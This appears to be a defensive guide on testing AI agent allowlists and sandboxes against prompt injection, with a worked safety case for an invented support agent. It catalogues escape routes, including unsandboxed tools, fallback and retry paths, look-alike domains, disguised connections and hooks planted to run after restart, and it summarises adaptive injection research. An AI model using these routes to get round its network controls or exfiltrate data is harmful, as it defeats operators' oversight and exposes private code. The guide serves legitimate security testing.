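A list of approved sites, whether permanent or chosen for one task, limits an agent only if software enforces it. A reviewer should ask for a test that tries to reach an unlisted address through each of the agent's tools. Strangers can write on some listed sites, so the reviewer should also ask for a test that puts hostile text on an approved source and records what the agent does.

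### Tools outside the filter

The test has to include every tool the agent can use. In Claude Code's local sandbox, for example, the domain list applies only to shell commands and the programs they start. According to Anthropic, the list doesn't limit WebFetch, the agent's built-in tool for reading web pages, which follows separate permission rules. Local tool servers and hooks (commands that Claude Code runs automatically at certain moments) also run outside the sandbox, with the user's full access. A tester who tries only shell commands could see all unlisted sites blocked and miss the other ways the agent can reach them.

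WebFetch rules can also add hosts to the sandbox's allowlist. If a user approves a new host for a shell command and asks not to be prompted again, Claude Code normally saves a WebFetch rule for that host, and the sandbox then allows the host in later sessions. The tester should check the combined settings on the running machine, not just the list the company wrote.

The firewall around GitHub's Copilot cloud agent has a similar gap. GitHub says the firewall covers only processes the agent starts through its Bash tool, not MCP servers or the set-up steps that run beforehand. When the firewall blocks a request, Copilot posts a warning with the address and the command. Those warnings are useful evidence, but an MCP server can contact an unlisted site without triggering one.

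Even a shell command can end up outside Claude Code's sandbox:

- If the sandbox can't start, because a component is missing or the machine runs native Windows, Claude Code by default runs commands without it. A setting called "failIfUnavailable" makes the program exit instead.
- If a command fails inside the sandbox, Claude may retry it outside. The user normally has to approve the retry, but an existing rule that allows the command also approves the retry, with no prompt. Setting "allowUnsandboxedCommands" to false turns retries off.
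- An operator can exempt commands that don't work in the sandbox, such as Docker. Those commands then have no network restrictions at all.

Anthropic says the shell sandbox alone is "not sufficient for fully unattended runs". Running the whole agent in a container or virtual machine with its own network filter puts the local tools behind one boundary, which is easier to test. Tools that run on a vendor's servers still need a separate check.

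### Two faults in the filter itself

A filter can fail even when the operator has configured it correctly. Official vulnerability records describe two faults of this kind in Anthropic's software, both now patched.

The first was a name-matching error in WebFetch. NIST's *CVE-2026-24052 Detail* reports that Claude Code versions before 1.0.111 checked only whether an address began with a trusted name, so a look-alike domain could pass and the agent might contact an attacker's site without asking the user. One of the trusted names was docs.python.org, which the invented company has also approved. Version 1.0.111 fixed the check. OSV's *GHSA-vhw5-3g5m-8ggf* (2026) adds that users with automatic updates already had the fix when the advisory appeared in February 2026, and advises everyone else to update.

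The second fault affected sandbox-runtime, the package Claude Code builds its sandbox on. According to GitLab's *CVE-2025-66479* (2025), the package didn't properly enforce network restrictions if the operator's policy listed no allowed domains. Version 0.0.16 fixed this. An empty list looks like the strictest policy, so an operator would have had little reason to suspect a problem.

GitLab gives the second fault a severity score of 2.3 out of 10, and INCIBE's *CVE-2025-66479* (2025) gives it 1.8 on a newer scale. Those scores describe the fault in general, but for a team whose safety case said "the agent has no network access", it would have removed the whole basis of the outbound claim. Reviewers should judge a fault by the claims that depend on it, even if its official score is low.

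### Requests that must fail

To check for these faults, the tester sets up a harmless web server that the company controls, leaves it off the allowlist, and tries to reach it through the agent in each way on the checklist below. The server's log is better evidence of whether a request arrived than the agent's account.

| Attempt | What a success would reveal |
|---|---|
| A shell command contacts the test server | The list isn't in force |
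| Each other tool contacts it, including web fetching, tool servers, hooks and set-up scripts | A tool outside the filter |
| A page on a listed test site redirects to it | A check that covers only the first address |
| A tool requests look-alikes of a listed name, which the company has registered for the test | A name-matching error |
| A tool requests the server by its numeric IP address | A filter that checks only names |
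| A listed name leads to a service on the agent's own machine | A filter that doesn't check where a name leads |
| A shell command contacts the server while the list is empty | An empty list that blocks nothing |
| The agent runs a command with part of the sandbox missing | Fallback to unfiltered commands |
| The agent retries a blocked command outside the sandbox | An exception that weakens the list |

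Search tools need a slightly different test, because the search provider may have fetched a page long before the agent asks for it. The tester can publish a unique phrase on a page outside the allowlist, wait for the search engine to index the page, and see whether the tool returns it.

The agent has to run the commands itself. Anthropic warns that anything a person types at Claude Code's own shell prompt usually runs outside the sandbox, so typing the commands by hand usually doesn't test the sandbox.

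Each attempt also needs a control in which the same tool successfully contacts a listed address. Most database drivers, for example, ignore the proxy and can't connect from inside the sandbox even to an approved host. If a tester used only such a driver, every request would fail and the list would seem to work.

For the invented company, the tester should also use the tool that fetches GitHub issues to request a repository outside the fixed set, and then a full web address. Both requests should fail.

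A single successful bypass disproves the assumption that the allowlist is enforced in that configuration. The tester doesn't need to repeat each test hundreds of times, because ordinary code mostly gives the same result each time. However, the checklist can't find every fault. Anthropic acknowledges that code in the sandbox may be able to disguise a connection to an unlisted host, because the proxy accepts the hostname the program supplies without checking it. A company that needs to rule this out should use a proxy that decrypts traffic. Passing every test also doesn't show that the approved destinations are safe.

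### Putting hostile text on an approved page

The standard benchmarks for prompt injection don't suit an agent with an allowlist, because they put their attacks in simulated tools or on specially built pages that the agent can't visit. If the tester adds the attack site to the list, the agent is no longer running under the policy the company wants to test. Other testing tools send hostile text straight to the model, which skips the browsing tool and any filtering between the website and the model.

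Chen, Toyoda and colleagues (2026), in *IPI-proxy*, describe a way around this. Their tool sits in a test network between the agent and the internet and changes approved pages on their way to the agent:

1. The agent requests a page from an approved site, and the proxy passes the request on unchanged.
2. The real site sends back its normal page.
3. The proxy checks that the address is one the tester has chosen and that the response is a web page.
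4. It picks an attack text from its library and inserts it into the page.
5. The agent receives the altered page under the approved site's name. The site itself never changes, so other visitors are unaffected.

The library contains 820 attack texts from six published collections. The proxy can embed each text as a hidden comment, as invisible page content or as ordinary prose, in any of six positions, which gives 820 × 3 × 6 = 14,760 combinations. The paper describes the tool but reports no success rates for any agent.

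The tool can also record a successful leak on a tracking server. But if the agent obeys the hostile text and tries to contact that server, the allowlist should block the connection, and the server's log will be empty, just as it would be if the agent had ignored the attack. To tell the two cases apart, the tester has to examine the agent's tool calls and the network proxy's record of blocked requests.

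So far, the tool alters only HTML pages. It would work for the support agent's visits to the Python manual, but probably not for tickets or GitHub issues that arrive through a connector as structured data. For those, the tester can plant hostile text in a copy of the ticket queue and in a test repository. Each attack should aim for something the agent's permissions allow, such as posting private code in a ticket comment or proposing a change that weakens a security check. All accounts and data in the test should be fake.

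A detector's score can't replace this test. In *BrowseSafe++*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked 15 models to classify pages as hostile or harmless, and separately had them carry out tasks on the hostile pages. In 74% of the cases where a model followed an injection, the same model had flagged that page when asked only to classify it.

### What 300 failed attacks can show

Suppose the support agent resists 300 attacks in a row. If each attack has a probability *p* of succeeding, and the trials are independent, the chance of 300 failures is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. The highest rate that is still reasonably consistent with the result is the one that makes this chance 5%:

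(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.01

If all 300 attacks fail, the tester can say with 95% confidence that attacks like those tested succeed less than about 1% of the time. When no attack succeeds, this upper bound is roughly three divided by the number of trials, so showing a rate below 0.1% would take about 3,000 attacks, all unsuccessful. A single success among the 300 would raise the upper bound to about 1.6%.

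An attack success rate of 1% may still be too high. If an attacker can post 100 comments, each with an independent 1% chance of working, the probability that at least one works is 63%.

It is also easy to run trials that are not independent. A tester might reach 300 trials by running 30 texts ten times each. If each text either always works on this agent or never does, the repeats add no information and the bound is about 9.5%. The 14,760 combinations have the same problem, because they are variations on 820 texts, many of them probably similar. A better plan is to draw texts at random and use each one once. The tester should also exclude any trial in which the agent never read the hostile text, for example because the browsing tool removed hidden comments from the page.

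The most important qualification is "like those tested". The calculation is valid if future attacks come from the same pool as the test attacks, as they might if strangers copied injections from the internet. An attacker targeting this particular company will instead look for an injection that works.

### Attackers who adapt

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) showed that tests that use a fixed set of attacks can be very misleading. The researchers examined 12 published defences against prompt injections and jailbreaks, which are attempts by users to get around a model's rules. The original evaluations of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero. The researchers attacked each defence in a loop, trying a text, scoring the result and using the score to write the next version. Against most of the defences, their attacks succeeded more than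 90% of the time.

One defence, which trains a model to ignore injected instructions, let through 2% of the attacks in a fixed benchmark but 96% of the adapted ones. Two others, which rely on special prompts, let through as few as 1% of the benchmark attacks but over 95% of the adapted ones. On a selected set of scenarios, the automated search succeeded in 69%, while the human participants, taken together, succeeded in all of them.

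Newer models resist indirect prompt injection much better, but attackers who can keep trying still get through. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts against 13 leading models. They succeeded 8,648 times, at least once against every model. The success rate ranged from 0.5% of attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

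*BrowseSafe++* allows a direct comparison between fixed and adapted attacks. For each of 1,024 tasks, the researchers started with an injection from their benchmark, most of which come from real websites. If it failed, other models studied the agent's response and rewrote the attack, for up to 64 attempts in all. These are the results for four of the seven agents:

| Agent's model | Original injection succeeds | Some version succeeds within 64 attempts |
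|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.1% | 30.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.5% | 65.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.6% | 78.8% |
| Kimi K2 | 0.6% | 95.4% |

The fixed test also ranks the models in the wrong order. Sonnet 5 has the worst score of the four in the first column and by far the best in the second. A company that chose its model based on the original injections could easily have picked a weaker one.

The success rate also depends on the goal of the attack. Adapted attacks succeeded in 41% of tasks where the goal was to make Sonnet 5 give a corrupted answer, but in only 8% of tasks where the goal was to change files, messages or other data. A reviewer should therefore ask for separate results for wrong answers and harmful actions.

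The strength of the attacker also affects the result. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) had 16 AI agents search together for a successful injection, sharing notes and their best attempts. They tested 100 scenarios, allowing up to 320 tries in each. In the main comparison, none of three weaker Gemini models found a successful injection against Google's Gemini 4 Argon within 150 tries in any scenario. When Argon itself was the attacker, it found one in 13 scenarios within 150 tries and in 34 within 320.

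A tester who used only one of the weaker attackers would have recorded up to 15,000 failures in a row. If the tester wrongly treated those attempts as independent, the formula would give an upper bound of 0.02% on the attacker's success rate per attempt. That bound would not have helped predict the stronger attacker's success rate.

These rates don't directly predict how often a company would suffer an attack. Kurakin and colleagues turned off the defences that Google puts around its models, and the attacker's goal was always an unrelated tool call, which could be harmless. Models might be more suspicious of a request to steal data. The attackers also saw the result of each attempt, whereas a stranger who posts a GitHub issue usually can't see how the company's agent reacts.

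That last difference is smaller than it seems, because the stranger can practise on their own copy of a commercially available agent. Guo and colleagues showed with their injections that practising on one model can help against another. A test that gives the attacker feedback therefore somewhat overstates the risk from a stranger, but a fixed test greatly understates it.

Defences outside the model may hold up better. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) tested Progent, which uses rules outside the model to restrict an agent's tool calls. Without Progent, attacks succeeded 58% of the time in a Slack application and 19% in a banking one. With it, the average success rate across three applications was 4.2% for the standard attack and 2.6% for one the researchers adapted to Progent. They call the contrast with other defences "suggestive,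 not conclusive", since they tried only one handmade template on a fairly weak model. The result is consistent with the case for an allowlist, which is also enforced outside the model.

The company should ask for the support agent to be tested with both fixed and adaptive attacks. A few hundred fixed texts will show whether the agent follows injections already in circulation. In the adaptive test, the attacker should know how the agent and its defences work and should see the result of each attempt. The test report should state which model or people carried out the attack, how many attempts they had per task, and on how many tasks they succeeded, because "no successful attacks" means very little without those details.

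### When to repeat the tests

When a source is added to the list, redirects and look-alike names need to be rechecked, and the agent needs to be tested with hostile text on that source. A new tool needs full tests of both the list and the agent, because it may bypass the filter and may also give an attacker new actions to exploit. An existing tool needs the same tests when it gains a permission, for example when a GitHub connector that could only read issues becomes able to comment on them.

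If the model changes, the company has to repeat the hostile-source test from the beginning, since resistance varies so much between models. It should also run the refusal checklist, because a new model may use tools that the old one ignored. If the vendor can replace the model automatically, the company should pin the version or arrange advance notice of changes.

Updates to the agent's software can change enforcement even if the company's settings stay the same. Before version 2.1.284, for example, Claude Code's proxy connected to whatever address an approved domain name resolved to, including services on the user's own machine. Before version 2.1.285, a project's settings could turn retries outside the sandbox back on after the user had turned them off. Both updates made the sandbox stricter, but a later one could introduce a new fault. The refusal checklist takes little time once automated,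 so a company can run it after every update and every night.

The adaptive test costs more, but the company should repeat it even if nothing in its own system has changed. Kurakin and colleagues got different results against the same agent because the attacker improved. Twice a year is a reasonable minimum, with an extra test when a much stronger model becomes available to attackers. Each report should record the date, the software and model versions, and an export of the list, so that anyone who later relies on the result can see which system it describes.

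## Writing a claim the evidence supports

In its deployment review, the invented company still claims that its support agent "reads only trusted sources". No test could confirm that, because "trusted" could describe a site's owner, its writers or its reputation. A safety case needs claims specific enough that a reviewer can say what would prove them wrong. A team might use an allowlist to support any of five claims, which need very different evidence.

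### "The agent meets no hostile text"

To support this claim, the team would have to establish all four premises for every allowlist entry, including for pages that nobody has written yet. The support agent reads GitHub issues and customers' tickets, and a single issue from a stranger is enough to defeat the claim, so the team should drop it. Changing "no hostile text" to "little hostile text" doesn't help unless the team says how little and how it measured that.

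The evidence could come close to supporting the claim if an agent read only a fixed set of documents, such as a 40-page manual, and somebody had checked the source of every page. The company would store a hash of each file and repeat the check after any change. The checker would still have to recognise any harmful instruction that looked like ordinary advice.

### "The agent reads only from this list"

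A team can test this claim by exporting the rules in force and checking that every tool is refused when it requests an unlisted site, and that requests to approved sites succeed. A program starting without an error doesn't show that the company's rules are in force. Anthropic says its sandbox runtime still starts if its settings file is missing, and blocks all network access. A tester who saw every unlisted site blocked would then be testing the built-in defaults rather than the company's list.

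The main threat to the claim is a tool that bypasses the filter, but engineers can bypass it too. An engineer who asks the support agent about an error will usually paste in the error message, which may include text that an outsider sent to the company's product. The claim should therefore say that the agent's tools fetch text only from the list. The evidence can support that narrower claim for one configuration on one date.

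### "An outsider with no write access to any listed source cannot place text before it"

The claim is false if "write access" means a login, because customers can't log in to the ticket queue but their emails appear there. If it means any route in the writer inventory, the claim holds provided that the allowlist is enforced, the expected owners still control the listed names, and the inventory is complete. The evidence for this is the inventory, a sample of passages traced to whoever first wrote them, and ownership checks, which must be recent because ownership can change. The main way the claim could fail is that the inventory missed a route.

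Even when the claim is true, it may convey very little. Anyone can open a GitHub account, so for the support agent, "an outsider with no write access" means someone who hasn't signed up yet. The team would tell a reviewer more by writing that any GitHub user and any customer can put text in front of the agent. The original wording suits an agent whose sources are closed to outsiders.

### "A hijacked agent cannot connect outside the list"

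This is usually the strongest of the five claims, because ordinary code enforces it and it holds however the hostile text arrived. The evidence comes from the same refusal tests, run on the assumption that the agent is trying to get out.

A disguised connection could defeat the claim. Docker describes this weakness as inherent in proxying encrypted web traffic. A delayed connection could also defeat it. Anthropic warns that a sandboxed session may be able to write to the files Claude Code loads its configuration from. The session could leave hooks or tool servers there that run outside the sandbox the next time somebody starts the program. A tester who stops at the end of the first session would miss this. The test should let the agent write wherever it can, restart the program normally, and check whether anything the agent left behind contacts the test server.

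The evidence can support the claim that the agent cannot connect to unapproved destinations through the routes tested. It does not establish that the agent cannot leak data, because a hijacked agent can still send data to approved destinations.

### "The list lowers exposure to opportunistic attacks"

An opportunistic attacker plants text where many agents might read it, without choosing a victim. Limiting an agent to a list of well-run sites probably reduces the number of such texts it encounters, compared with open browsing. Khodayari and colleagues found lower injection rates on popular domains, which supports this, and the company can add evidence by scanning the pages its own agent has read.

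The main reason the claim could be wrong is that the allowlisted pages may be worse than the average for popular sites, as job listings were in that study. The claim also shouldn't extend to packages, because the npm worms spread opportunistically and arrived through an approved registry.

A year without incidents at the company would be weak evidence that its allowlist works, because a company with no allowlist would probably have had no incidents either. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that recorded incidents are few, although practitioners ranked prompt injection first in an August 2026 list of risks, for the third year in a row. The claim is reasonable for web text if the team presents it as a reduction from a stated baseline.

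It says nothing about a targeted attacker, because the two risks follow different arithmetic. Let *w* be the share of the agent's reading that comes from a source, and *h* the share of that source's pages that already carry hostile text. The chance that a page the agent reads is hostile is an average over the sources:

*w*₁*h*₁ + *w*₂*h*₂ + *w*₃*h*₃ + …

Suppose one page in 10,000 is hostile on the open web and in GitHub issues, and the other allowlisted sources have none. If the agent reads 1,000 pages a day and a tenth of them are GitHub issues, it reads three or four hostile pages a year, compared with about 36 if it browsed freely. With these made-up numbers, the allowlist cuts opportunistic exposure by 90%.

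A targeted attacker can choose the source most likely to work, so their chance of success can be higher than the average across sources. Let *a*ᵢ be the chance that an attack succeeds if the attacker writes on source *i*. The attacker's overall chance is at least the largest *a*ᵢ. If the chance is 10% through a GitHub issue, 4% through a ticket and 0.01% through the Python manual, the attacker will write a GitHub issue. Removing the manual from the allowlist doesn't change this attacker's chance, and removing GitHub lowers it only to 4%.

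### The support agent's case

Suppose the company has fixed the problems the reviewer found. The sandbox can reach only the wiki, the ticket queue, the Python manual and an internal package mirror, all of them read-only. A separate tool fetches issues from 12 GitHub repositories. A service outside the sandbox holds the credentials for posting. An engineer must approve each ticket comment before the service posts it, and must review each pull request before it is merged.

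The case's main claim can then be that an outsider who plants text in one of the agent's sources cannot obtain private code or change the company's product unless an engineer approves a harmful comment or pull request. Both the company and the results in the table are invented.

| Premise | Evidence | Open defeater |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's tools fetch text only from the five listed sources | Rules exported and all refusal tests passed on December 1, 2026 | Engineers paste outside text into their questions |
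| The approved parties still run the listed names | Ownership records checked on November 30; alerts switched on | A hacked site may keep the same records |
| The company knows who can write to each source | Writer inventory; 50 items traced from each internal source | The sample may have missed a route |
| A hijacked agent cannot get private code to an outsider without approval | Refusal tests, including a restart; no such leak in 60 adaptive test tasks | An untested way out of the sandbox |
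| Engineers refuse harmful comments and pull requests | They refused 27 of 30 harmful requests planted as a test | They approved three |

The last premise is the weakest. Engineers missed 3 of the 30 planted requests (10%), and with so small a sample, the true miss rate could be as high as about 27%. At a 10% miss rate, an attacker who could trigger ten harmful requests would have a 65% chance of getting at least one through.

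The team might therefore change the design before signing the case. For example, the posting service could refuse all comments on customers' tickets from any session that has read private code. This would close the easiest route for a leak, but would also block some useful replies. Engineers would then have to judge only the remaining comments and the pull requests.

The main claim does not cover the risk of false answers. In 14 of the 60 adaptive tests, the attacker made the agent give a false answer, and an engineer might act on one. The head of engineering could accept this risk until the case expires, provided that answers identify any advice that came from a stranger. The acceptance needs to record who made it and why, or nobody will feel obliged to revisit it.

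The case expires on June 1, 2027, six months after the adaptive test. If nobody has renewed it by then, the agent loses access to private code. Any of these events reopens it sooner:

- The company adds a source, a tool or a permission, or changes the model.
- An update to the agent's software fails a refusal test.
- A source opens to new writers, for instance when the ticket queue starts to accept web chat.
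- Somebody credibly reports that an outsider has hacked or taken over a listed site.
- Private data leaves in a test or an incident.
- Engineers refuse fewer than nine in ten planted requests.
- A much stronger model becomes available to attackers.

The deployment review needs a summary of all this. Here is the weak version beside one that the evidence supports:

| Weak version | Corrected version |
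|---|---|
| The agent reads only trusted sources, so prompt injection is not a significant risk. | The agent's tools fetch text only from five listed sources. Any GitHub user and any customer can write in some of them, so we assume that hostile text will reach the agent and will sometimes work. |
| The allowlist prevents data leaks. | On December 1, 2026, the agent could not reach an unlisted server by any route we tested. Private code could still reach an outsider if an engineer approved a harmful comment or pull request. |
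| We have had no attacks. | The list probably reduces chance encounters with hostile web pages. We claim no reduction in targeted attacks. |
| Security has approved the agent. | This approval covers the attached versions and settings, and expires on June 1, 2027. |

A manager may find the corrected version less reassuring, but it is much more useful to whoever later has to decide whether to give the agent a new tool.

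### How vendors word their own claims

OpenAI set a good example in January 2026 when it described how ChatGPT checks links. It guaranteed only that ChatGPT won't end up "quietly leaking user-specific data through the URL itself" when it loads a page or an image. It then said that the check does not automatically guarantee that a page's content is trustworthy, that a site won't try to manipulate the user, that a page contains no harmful instructions, or that browsing is safe in every sense.

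The guarantee is narrowly worded. "Quietly" excludes cases where a user sees a warning and continues, and "through the URL itself" excludes uploads and connected apps. But "guarantee" is too strong, because OpenAI says only that an address already public on the web is "much less likely" to contain private data, and an agent can still leak a little information by choosing among public pages. A safety case should copy the narrow scope but not the word "guarantee".

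Anthropic's current Claude Code documentation says that isolation "reduces the impact of a breach, but it does not eliminate risk". It adds that any setup with outgoing network access can leak data the agent can read, and any setup with a writable project folder lets the agent change the code there.

According to the same page, prompts and the files Claude reads go to Anthropic, or to the provider the customer has configured, with or without a sandbox. A company that uses an outside provider's model therefore can't claim that its private code never leaves the company. The main claim about the support agent, that an outsider who plants text can't obtain the code, avoids this problem because it doesn't rule out sending code to the provider.

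Docker describes its network rules as "one layer of security, not the only layer". It warns that allowing a broad domain such as github.com lets in content written by users and may give an agent a way to send data out. Its advice to allow only domains "you trust with your data" is a good test for where an agent should send data but a poor one for what it should read, because a company may be happy to store its code on GitHub without trusting everyone who opens an issue there.

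### What official guidance now says

On May 1, 2026, the US cybersecurity agency CISA (2026) announced *Careful Adoption of Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI) Services*, guidance it wrote with the US National Security Agency and agencies in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and Britain. The text on the Australian Cyber Security Centre's website lists incomplete or outdated allowlists as a risk because they may give agents more access than intended. It also lists web search as a route for indirect prompt injection.

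The agencies recommend keeping an approved list of tools and versions, checking regularly that they are still secure, and not relying on any single security mechanism. They also recommend human approval before actions where errors could have serious consequences, such as outgoing network connections. The system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval.

The guidance also tells organisations to verify that outside components come from "trusted sources", the kind of phrase that caused trouble in the support agent's review. Hostile versions of Nx Console and keyv came from their real publishers' accounts, so a team that follows this advice should say what it checked, such as the publisher, the hash or the age of the release.

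The six agencies also make a stricter recommendation, that organisations use agentic AI only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. The support agent doesn't obviously qualify, because it reads private code, however carefully the company has written its allowlist. A company that wants to follow the guidance should either remove that access or record why it considers the task low-risk.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) issued interim advice on AI agents in August 2026. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*, the NCSC recommends blocking connections by default where possible and using allowlists or service-aware proxies for the connections an agent needs. It also tells organisations not to rely solely on safeguards built into the model or the agent's software. DIGIT reports that the NCSC says agents should always run in a sandbox,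 and that an isolated, disconnected environment is the most robust choice for particularly high-risk work. Formal guidance will eventually replace this advice, so any safety case that cites the advice should give its date.

The NCSC also warned that agents may discover weaknesses in the controls around them. That is a reason to limit the outbound claim to tested routes and to repeat the tests when the company adopts a more capable model.

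David C of the NCSC argues that if a system can't tolerate the remaining risk of prompt injection, the system may not be a good use for a language model. He also suggests watching for failed tool calls, since attackers will probably need several attempts. A blocked request in the support agent's log may therefore be an early warning as well as proof that the filter works.

Security teams also use the lists of common risks published by OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security. OWASP (2025) released its first list for agents in December 2025. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* highlights the list's principle of "least agency", which means giving an agent only the autonomy it needs for a safe, bounded task. This principle applies to what an agent can do at an allowlisted source, as well as to which sources it can reach.

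The OWASP categories are useful prompts for finding defeaters, but a team shouldn't use them as a checklist for approved sources. OWASP files EchoLeak under goal hijacking. It files Invariant Labs' GitHub attack under the supply chain, as an example of how easily attackers can poison the components an agent uses, but nobody had tampered with GitHub's connector. A reviewer who looked only for a poisoned component would find nothing wrong and might never ask who can open an issue.

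The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says that externally facing agents are more exposed to untrusted input because they interact with public channels. This is generally true, but the distinction could similarly mislead a team, because the support agent serves only the company's engineers and still reads text from strangers all day. Teams should classify an agent by who writes the text it reads rather than by who uses it.

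### Main barrier or one layer

People who accept all of this still disagree about how much credit an allowlist deserves. Vardanyan gives it a lot while arguing that specialised browser agents should replace general-purpose ones. Vardanyan argues that detection only makes attacks less likely to succeed, whereas a limit written in code can eliminate a class of attack.

That argument is strongest for narrow jobs, and Vardanyan doesn't rely on the allowlist alone. The program that clicks for the agent could also block any button labelled "refund" or "delete" unless it has explicit confirmation. This matters because a hijacked agent on an approved site can press the same buttons as one that hasn't been hijacked.

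Others give credit only for limiting the harm after an injection succeeds. *Agentic AI and Security* (2025) includes the assessment that no agentic system is secure against these attacks. It recommends splitting a job so that each part lacks at least one element of Willison's "lethal trifecta" (private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out). Under this approach, an allowlist counts if it removes the way to send data out, which it fails to do if an attacker can collect data through an approved site.

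David C passes on an even stricter rule from a discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes a party's text, its privileges should drop to that party's. After reading a stranger's issue, the support agent would have only the stranger's permissions and couldn't open private code. That would stop the theft, but it would also stop the agent from comparing the issue with the company's code, which is often what the engineer wants.

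One way to settle the argument for a particular agent is to imagine removing each control in turn. Here is the result for the support agent:

| Control removed | What a hijacked agent could then do |
|---|---|
| Allowlist | Send private code to any server at once |
| Approval of ticket comments | Post private code on a ticket that the attacker opened |
| Review of pull requests | Put the attacker's change into the company's product |

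The allowlist is essential, because the other two controls wouldn't stop a leak without it. But calling it the main barrier would be misleading when the main claim also fails if either of the others is removed. An agent that reads one closed manual and can only answer its user has no comments or pull requests to control. For that agent, the allowlist may well be the main barrier, and Vardanyan's position is right.

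A strict list also has drawbacks. OpenAI argues that rigid lists of trusted sites cause frequent warnings and false alarms, which can train people to click through without thinking. NVIDIA seems to say the opposite, that tightly scoped allowlists reduce approval fatigue. Both can be right, because the number of prompts depends on how many of the agent's requests the list covers. If an agent makes 200 requests a day and the list covers 99% of them, the user sees two prompts. At 90% coverage, the user sees 20 and will probably read them less carefully.

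NVIDIA's compromise is to ask the user about unlisted connections by default and add a company-wide blocklist that users can't override. An employee could still approve an attacker's new domain, so refusing unlisted connections without asking is safer for an agent that handles private data.

Refusing unlisted sources takes up less of people's attention, but it means the agent fails at some tasks. Employees may then paste the missing page into the chat or use a tool that the company hasn't approved. The company should therefore review refused requests every month and add sources that people clearly need, after the usual checks. If it adds dozens, the job is probably too broad for one agent, and splitting it between two would keep each list short.
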